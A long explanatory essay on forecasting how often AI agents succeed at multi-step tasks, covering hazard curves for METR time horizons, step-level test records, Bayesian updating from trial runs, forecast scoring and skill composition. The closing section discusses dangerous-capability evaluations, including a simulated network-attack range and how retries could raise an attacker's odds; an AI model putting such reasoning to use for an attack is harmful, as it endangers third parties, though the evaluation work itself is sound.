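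Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model, which convinced Ord to accept the correction in February. Most of the estimates were close to 0.6, while the value for people was about 0.37. Ord's response, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that a better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

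The table shows what the curves predict for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column uses the curve shape fitted to people, with the same horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The Weibull curve forecasts higher success rates than the constant hazard for tasks longer than the horizon and lower rates for shorter ones. At four times the horizon, its forecast is more than three times as high. A company that delegates only short tasks has more reason to worry about the lower forecasts, since at a quarter of the horizon the forecast failure rate rises from 16% to 26%.

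The falling hazard applies within one connected task, so a forecaster can't use it for several separate tasks in a row. With k at 0.6, this agent has about a 9% chance of completing one eight-hour task. If it does eight unrelated one-hour tasks, each with an independent 50% chance of success, it has a 0.4% chance of completing all eight.

The shape also affects how long a company can expect to wait for reliable models. Ord observes that k has changed little as models improved, and that nearly all of the progress came from a lower hazard at every length. If that continues and horizons double every four months, a constant hazard implies that models will take about 11 months to go from completing half of the jobs of a given length to completing 90% of them. With k at 0.6, the wait is about 18 months.

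Neither curve is reliable far from the 50% point. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and three seconds with k at 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he would find it more plausible before seeing any data. He calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain, and METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

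### The same pattern in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives estimated success rates on OpenAI researchers' tasks that take two to four hours and four to eight hours. These rates allow a rough check on the curves outside METR's set. The second range is twice as long as the first, so each model gives a forecast of the second success rate from the first.

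| Month | 2–4 hours, measured | 4–8 hours, constant hazard | 4–8 hours, k = 0.6 | 4–8 hours, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 31% | 35% |

Measured success falls more slowly than either forecast predicts. The figures imply a k of about 0.45 in both months, but the ranges are so wide that this is only a crude estimate. Assuming a constant hazard gives a forecast of 21% for October, well below the measured 35%.

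A constant hazard does even worse when extended to shorter tasks. If a typical task in the shorter range takes three hours, a constant hazard that matches the October figure for that range gives an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes. A Weibull curve through both October figures gives about ten minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, after adjusting it upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google.

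Naam uses these numbers to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist might need as little as a tenth of the time, so the same job would be much shorter if METR timed specialists. His comparison also uses extrapolated horizons instead of ones that METR measured.

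METR accepts part of the criticism, saying that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. A forecaster at the invoice company should therefore not apply a horizon from METR's chart to the payments investigation. The shape of the curve may carry over better than its position, so a sensible approach is to measure the agent on about 50 of the company's own jobs, of varying length, and fit the curve to the results.

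### Why the hazard appears to fall

METR's curves use the length of each task and whether the agent completed it, with no record of when a run went wrong. They therefore show only that agents complete long tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts. A hazard that falls as a task goes on is one of several possible explanations.

Agents can recover from errors. In a long task, an agent has time to run the tests, see one fail and fix the mistake, while in a short task it may submit the answer before noticing. An agent that has understood a task well enough to get through the first hour may also be unlikely to fail later. But the SWE-agent figures, in which GPT-4 did much worse after a failed edit, suggest that recovery is often difficult.

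Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent has a constant hazard on every task, but a half-life of three hours on half of them and 26 minutes on the others. Its average success is 81% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. This average falls much like a Weibull curve with a falling hazard, because almost all successes on long tasks are on the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in his original paper. The same effect made products of average accuracies too low for mixtures of easy and hard questions.

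METR's repeated runs show that difficulty varies a great deal among tasks that take people a similar amount of time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every attempt at every task, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, compared with the roughly two thirds that METR measured.

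OpenAI's success rates also vary by type of work. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. A single success rate for "three-hour tasks" averages over these differences.

Retries help only where the agent's results vary from run to run, so the company should check how much its jobs differ in difficulty before it relies on retries. Running ten past jobs five times each would give a rough idea.

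The last explanation is that human time is a poor measure of the number of steps. A four-hour task may take a person longer than a one-hour task mainly because there is more to read, which a model does almost instantly. Suppose that the number of steps where an agent can fail grows as t^0.6, so that a four-hour task has about 2.3 times as many as a one-hour task. If the agent has the same chance of failing at each of these steps, its success rate follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, and its hazard falls per minute of human time even though it is constant per step.

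Errors in the human times add to this effect. If METR's experts guess that a task takes 16 hours when it really takes six, an agent's success on it makes 16-hour tasks look easier than they are. Underestimating a task's time makes shorter tasks look harder than they are. Both errors flatten the curve, which lowers k. Guesses are most common among the longest tasks.

These explanations can all be true at once, and each can produce nearly the same line, so separating them takes different data, not a different curve. Running each task several times shows how much tasks differ in difficulty, and counting the actions in successful runs shows how the number of steps grows with human time. To measure recovery, someone has to read the runs and mark each mistake and whether the agent fixed it.

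### Tests with visible steps

Some long tests have steps that the testers can see, so they don't need to use human time as a substitute. One of the clearest examples is the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten runs, and a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training) did so in six of ten.

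An average of 16 steps says very little about how often a model finishes. All of the patterns in this table have the same average:

| Pattern of runs | Average steps | Runs that finish |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half fail at the first step and half finish | 16 | 50% |
| Each step succeeds 95.3% of the time | 16 | 22% |
| Every run stops after step 16 | 16 | 0% |

If a model completes an average of A steps out of 32, the share of runs that finish is at most A / 32 and at least A − 31 (or zero if A is below 31). An average of 30 is therefore consistent with anywhere from 0% to 94% of runs finishing, and only an average above 31 guarantees that any run finishes.

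Estimating the finishing rate from the average number of steps completed can go badly wrong if we assume that every step is equally risky. Suppose that in a 32-step task every run completes the first 28 steps, but only 20% complete the next one, and those runs all finish. The average is 28.8 steps. If every step were equally risky, the same average would imply a success rate of about 99.4% per step, and 81% of runs would finish instead of 20%.

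The average number of steps completed is still useful when no model finishes the task. If two models both finish none of ten runs, but one averages 4 steps and the other 16, the second has made more progress. The average can rise for a long time while the finishing rate stays at zero, as the product rule predicts for a composite task with many components.

The two results for Mythos Preview measure the finishing rate directly, but each comes from only ten runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If both checkpoints had a true finishing rate of about 50%, the newer one would still finish at least three more runs than the older one about one time in eight. A small improvement on each step could also explain the change. If the task had 32 independent, equally risky steps, raising the success rate per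 step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the finishing rate from 30% to 60%.

A more informative record gives, for each step, the number of runs that reached it and the number that got past it. Dividing the second number by the first gives the step's conditional success rate, and by the chain rule the product of these rates is exactly the share of runs that finished. In the example with the hard step, the first 28 rates are 100%, the next is 20%, and the last three are 100%. The developers could see which step to work on. A forecaster could see that the last three rates rest on only two runs, so a model that gets past the hard step more often might still fail at a later one.

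## Forecasting a combination that has never been tested

Suppose the company has to decide whether to use the invoice agent before it can test the agent on 1,000 complete invoices. The accuracies of the agent's five steps support at least four forecasts. Multiplying the accuracies gives 0.805. The forecast is 0.83 with moderate dependence between successive steps, 0.986 with a perfect check and one independent retry per step, and 0.49 if poor conditions triple every error rate. The company can't tell from the component tests which of these assumptions is right.

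If the steps are as accurate in the full job as they were alone and the agent gets no retries, the limits are 0.79 and 0.90, which leaves little room for dependence between the steps to matter. The company should therefore look first at working conditions and retries.

### Borrowing a shortfall from a similar task

The easiest evidence to get comes from a composite task that someone else has already tested. That task should resemble the job in the ways that have affected results most, such as whether one wrong step fails the whole task and whether the model writes out its steps. For the invoice job, the closest match is probably the bug repairs and proofs in *CODEWALK*, where two frontier models scored between 42% and 92% of their product baselines on sets of two or three problems, with a median of 82%. Multiplying the invoice job's product baseline of 0.805 by 0.82 gives a forecast of 0.66,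 and using the lowest and highest percentages gives 0.34 and 0.74.

A match on the model and the way of joining tasks isn't enough to forecast an untested combination. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) joined pairs of programs so that the output of one became the input of the other. They had DeepSeek-R1 predict a program's output, fill in missing code, and translate programs into another language.

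| Task | One program | Two, baseline | Two, measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predict the output | 94.1% | 89% | 79.1% |
| Fill in missing code | 69.5% | 48% | 17.4% |
| Translate Java to C | 94.0% | 88% | 91.6% |
| Translate Python to C | 82.4% | 68% | 86.0% |
| Translate Java to Fortran | 58.4% | 34% | 52.8% |

A forecaster who used the ratio of measured accuracy to baseline from the translation tasks would have predicted between 50% and 75% accuracy on pairs of missing-code problems, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 17%.

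Some of these differences may come from how the researchers built the pairs. They could join only programs with matching input and output types, and those programs may have been easier than average, which would help the translations beat their baseline. In the missing-code task, the prompt for a single program asked for plain code, while the prompt for a pair asked for both pieces in a structured data format, so formatting errors may explain part of the drop.

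### Twenty runs of the whole job

A few runs of the real job are usually more useful than a borrowed ratio. Suppose the agent gets 14 of 20 complete invoices right. The company gives its four forecasts equal weight at first, then adjusts the weights according to how likely each forecast made that result.

| Forecast | Assumption | Chance of exactly 14 right in 20 | Weight after the runs |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
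| 0.49 | Poor conditions triple every error rate | 3.1% | 15% |
| 0.805 | Steps are independent and as accurate as alone | 10.2% | 50% |
| 0.83 | Moderate dependence between successive steps | 6.9% | 34% |
| 0.986 | Perfect check and one independent retry per step | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

The runs practically rule out the forecast with retries, and the weighted average of the other forecasts is 0.76. The runs hardly help to choose between the forecasts of 0.805 and 0.83. The company would need about 1,900 runs to tell those two apart reliably, and few decisions depend on the difference.

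This calculation considers only four possible accuracies, and none of them is close to the 0.70 that the agent scored. A beta distribution allows any accuracy from 0 to 1. The company can start from the borrowed forecast of 0.66 and treat it as worth ten runs, as if it had already seen 6.6 successes and 3.4 failures. That gives a starting range from about 0.36 to 0.91, wide enough to cover most of the shortfalls in *CODEWALK*. Adding the 20 real runs gives

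(6.6 + 14) / (10 + 20) = 0.69

with a 95% range from about 0.51 to 0.84. The range includes 0.71, the accuracy that the company later finds on 1,000 invoices after allowing for grading errors.

Counting the borrowed forecast as ten runs is a judgement. The exact weight matters little here because the two kinds of evidence agree. Counting the forecast as 40 runs would give 0.67, and ignoring it would give 0.70. If the agent had got 19 of the 20 invoices right, a weight of ten runs would give 0.85 and a weight of 40 would give 0.76, so the company would need more runs.

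Fourteen out of 20 is also below the lower limit of 0.79, but an agent with an accuracy of 0.79 would get 14 or fewer right about 23% of the time.

### Correcting the forecasts for other jobs

If the company wants to forecast many jobs built from the same steps, it can run some of them, compare each result with the product of the job's step accuracies, and use the differences to correct the forecasts for the rest. If there are too many possible jobs to choose from sensibly, it can pick the ones to run at random, as *Skill-Mix* does with sets of skills.

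The forecast for an untested job depends on the form of the correction. If the invoice job's accuracy is 0.70 and the product of its step accuracies is 0.805, the company could multiply every job's product by 0.87. It could also assume that the loss comes from the four joins between the five steps, and multiply by 0.966 for each join. For an eight-step job with a product of 0.75, the first correction gives 0.65 and the second gives 0.59. For a two-step job with a product of 0.92, they give 0.80 and 0.89. Both corrections fit the invoice job equally well, so results from that job can't distinguish them, but about 135 runs of the two-step job probably would.

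A correction always looks good on the jobs used to fit it, so the company should test it by forecasting jobs that it left out of the fit. It has to leave out whole jobs, because different runs of one job share the same steps and the same awkward joins. If it plans to forecast jobs that contain a new step, it should also take each existing step in turn and leave out every job that contains it.

Researchers choose what to leave out in the same way. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) leaves out tasks to test forecasts for new tasks, and trains on three whole benchmarks to forecast a fourth. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) leaves out whole model families, since two models from one family may be so similar that one model's results reveal the other's.

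### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. For one forecast p on a job where the share of successes turns out to be s,

Brier score = s(1 − s) + (p − s)²

If the agent gets 70 of 100 fresh invoices right, the forecast of 0.69 scores 0.210, the plain product scores 0.221, and the forecast of 0.986 scores 0.292. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, slightly better than the 0.254 for the forecast of 0.49.

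The first part of the formula depends only on the job, so Brier scores from jobs of different difficulty aren't comparable. Always forecasting 0.9 on a job that succeeds 90% of the time gets an excellent-looking score of 0.09. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) includes a simulated agent that has a 0.9 probability of passing each test. No method can do better on this agent than always forecasting its average success rate, because nothing about a test shows whether the agent will pass it.

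The company should therefore compare its correction with simple alternatives on the same left-out jobs, such as the plain product, the accuracy of the weakest step, and the average accuracy on the other jobs. Moderate errors add little to the second part of the formula (a forecast that is ten points out adds only 0.01 to the score), so it takes many jobs, with plenty of runs of each, to show that one method is better than another.

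Another metric, the *AUROC*, measures only how well a forecaster ranks successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A product of step scores can rank cases well for the wrong reason. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) had agents state their confidence at each step, then multiplied the confidences to identify failed runs. To check the method, it replaced the confidences with unrelated values, including random numbers. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, products of these values had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, matching or beating the real products in every comparison but one.

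The likely explanation is run length, because a product of numbers below one shrinks as a run gets longer, and a failing agent tends to keep going. The effect was weaker on a shopping test and small on a third benchmark. Anyone who scores a product forecast on jobs of different lengths should compare it with a forecast that uses only the number of steps.

### A correction that does not transfer

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) gives the strongest evidence that a correction can work on the combinations used to fit it and fail on others. Its experiments use *soft prompts*, which are small blocks of numbers placed before the model's input and trained while the model itself stays fixed. Each block taught a model one skill, such as moving the first digit of a string to the end or changing the total in a record.

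When two blocks had to work together in one call to the model, mean accuracy was at most 7.6% on each of the seven models tested. When one call applied the first skill and a second call applied the other skill to the result, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. The 88.2% includes one skill that had failed to train, and excluding that skill raises it to 98.1%. For the digit skills, accuracy in one call was significantly below the product baseline for all 27 ordered pairs on all four models.

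The skills did combine almost perfectly with operations that the model had learned beforehand and that had appeared next to them in training. In another experiment, on two small models, the researchers trained each skill beside other newly learned blocks, and median accuracy on pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. When they replaced each partner with another block that performed the same operation and scored at least 90% on its own, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

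Component scores can't predict this drop, because the old and new partners both had high scores. The company could face the same problem if it replaced its tool for finding orders with another of equal accuracy, because the old correction would apply to a combination no longer in use.

Repairing failed pairs didn't solve the problem either. On one small model, the researchers further trained the second skill's block on combinations with several first skills, but left one out. Accuracy was 90.4% on the combinations in training and 10.4% with the left-out skill, compared with 5.7% before any repair. In another test, training a block on only eight examples of a pair lowered its accuracy at its original skill to between 0.9% and 23%, unless the training also included that skill. A component score from before a repair may therefore be out of date afterwards.

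These results come from synthetic tasks on models with at most 7 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. The researchers added several of the tests, including the replacement of partners, after seeing earlier results. Commercial agents usually get their skills as written instructions or code. The closest test in *When Skills Fail to Compose* gave the 7-billion-parameter model written procedures with worked examples. One call then came within ten points of two calls on 17 of 29 pairs, including almost all the pairs that edited different parts of a record. Ten pairs still interfered, including all six in which the order of the edits mattered.

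Someone who can't test a combination in advance can reduce the risk of a wrong forecast by running each step in a separate call. In these experiments, the product baseline was close to the measured accuracy when the skills ran in separate calls, but far too high when both ran in one call.

### Forecasts from a profile of abilities

A different approach predicts success from what a task demands, without a list of steps. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model follow written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Levels run from 0, for no demand of that kind, to 5 or more. The researchers also rated how hard each answer would be to guess.

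In the simplest illustration, a system has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because it has only level 2 in the second ability, where the question requires level 4, and its extra strength in the third ability doesn't make up for that.

Zhou and colleagues use one of the scales, "volume", for bundled tasks, so that getting one of ten easy additions wrong doesn't make a system look worse at arithmetic than it is.

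For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They compared it with a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The table gives each method's average AUROC across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate models.

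| Questions to predict | Ratings of demands | Words in the question | Trained language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The model's average accuracy, the figure people usually look up, would have an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every question the same forecast. The ratings do much better, even on unfamiliar benchmarks, and their predicted probabilities were on average within about four percentage points of the actual success rates. The forecasts were weaker for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83.

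None of these tests had the predictor forecast a new combination of familiar skills, so they don't show how well ratings would predict a composite like the invoice job. Any such method also has to assume how several demands combine. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) includes a setting for this and tests whether the method recovers the abilities that the researchers gave 20 simulated systems. This kind of simulation can show that the method works if its assumptions are right, but testing those assumptions requires real composites.

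*PACE* (2026) selects cheap, single-answer questions to stand in for expensive agent tests, on the grounds that both require many of the same abilities. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks to predict a task's difficulty from its description. Each agent made only 1.2 attempts per task on average, so it is hard to tell from the data whether an agent always fails a task or fails it half the time.

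Fang and colleagues instead built a classifier to predict whether an answer was right from features of the model's written reasoning, such as its length and how often it branched. They trained it on answers about single programs and tested it on chains of two and three. For DeepSeek-R1, the classifier was correct about 75% of the time on pairs of output-prediction problems and 73% on triples.

Always predicting a right answer would have done better, because R1 answered 79% of both correctly. Across output prediction and missing code, the classifier did worse than always guessing the more common result in five of eight comparisons on chains, and was at most about three points better in the others. The comparison is rough because the classifier's test questions were only a sample. The method also needs the finished reasoning, so it can be used to choose which answers to check but not to forecast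 accuracy on a job in advance.

### How people misjudge products

When people guess the chance that several events will all happen instead of calculating it, they usually guess too high. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a series of them. Their choices suggested that they judged the series to be nearly as likely as each event in it. They therefore overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

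A manager who sees that an agent scored 90% on each of ten component skills may expect it to complete the whole job much more often than the 35% given by the product rule. The manager may also underestimate how much retries raise the chance of at least one success.

People tend to overestimate the probability of a combination of events even when they know the individual events well. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that people with more experience of the individual events gave estimates that followed the true probabilities more closely, but were still too high. A manager who tests the components more thoroughly and then guesses the composite accuracy is therefore still likely to guess too high.

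Listing the stages and multiplying their probabilities can cause the opposite mistake, which critics call the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would imply a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

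In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) quotes and responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who blames three habits for estimates that come out too low when forecasters multiply the probabilities of many stages. Forecasters use the ordinary probability of a stage when they need its probability given that all the earlier stages succeeded. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so every stage they add lowers the total. If someone guesses 50% for each of six stages and the true conditional probability of each is 90%, the product is under 2% when it should be 53%.

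Jefftk had used the method to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He replied that his estimates had been conditional and that he knew of no plausible alternative route. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being in a world where several unlikely things have already happened, but argued that listing the stages makes people think about what could go wrong. He added that businesses do this successfully when they predict how many visitors will buy something.

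The comparison with businesses helps explain when the method works. A shop can count how many people reached the payment page and how many of them paid, so its figures are already conditional, whereas Silver had to guess his. The invoice company is in between, because it measured each step, but not within complete runs.

The chain rule is correct, and the objections to the method, which Yudkowsky recommends avoiding altogether, concern the numbers people put into it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out a similar weakness in adding up alternative routes. Ten routes with a guessed chance of 5% each seem to give a total of up to 50%, but if the true chance is 0.5% each, the total is at most 5%.

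### Which way an error hurts

If the company relies on the agent, a forecast that is too high is the dangerous error. If the forecast is 0.805 and the true accuracy is 0.71, the agent will get about 950 more invoices wrong per 10,000 than the company expected. The company should plan around the lower end of its range, 0.51, until it has run more jobs from start to finish.

For a dangerous capability, the harmful error is a forecast that is too low. Suppose a harmful task has four steps and a model succeeds at each 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a one in 10,000 chance of completing the task, but this may understate the risk because it assumes a single attempt and independent failures.

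| Assumption | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---:|
| One attempt, independent steps | 0.01% |
| 1,000 independent attempts at the whole task | 10% |
| One attempt, and the steps always succeed or fail together | 10% |
| 20 independent tries at each step, keeping each success | 60% |

The last row assumes that someone can recognise a successful step. Better prompts or tools can also improve every step at once. If they raised each step's success rate from 10% to 50%, the chance of completing the task in one attempt would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 16.

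Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues examine a published result of this kind. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models on a task with four milestones. They started the agent ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, and both models failed every time. From these results, Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt was below one in 2,700.

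If forty attempts at the whole task had all failed, the true success rate could still be about 7%, by the rule of three. The figure of one in 2,700 is about 200 times lower because it comes from multiplying the milestone probabilities, so it depends on the assumptions behind that multiplication. It also applies to a single attempt, and Phuong and colleagues claim nothing about repeated ones. If the true chance were one in 2,700 and attempts were independent, 1,000 attempts would include at least one success 31% of the time.

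To rule out a dangerous capability, an evaluator should calculate the upper limit on the success rate for the whole task, which is the success rate at the weakest step, and then adjust it for as many retries as an attacker could make. If the adjusted limit is still low, dependence between the steps can't push the success rate above it. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to test the complete task.

Complete runs also have a weakness when success is rare. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models while attempting a linked series of biology tasks over eight weeks. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core series, compared with 5 of the 76 without them.

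The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with language models cutting success by three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues say that the low completion rates limited their statistical power. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, over four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

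The intermediate steps were more informative. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored, but these results aren't independent, because the same people attempted most of the steps and had to pass the earlier ones to reach the later ones. The estimated probability that language models helped people progress, from a statistical model, was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Looking only at the final result might suggest that the language models made no difference, while looking only at the steps might lead someone to expect more people to finish. The language models in the trial date from mid-2025, so neither result is a good guide to what newer ones would do.
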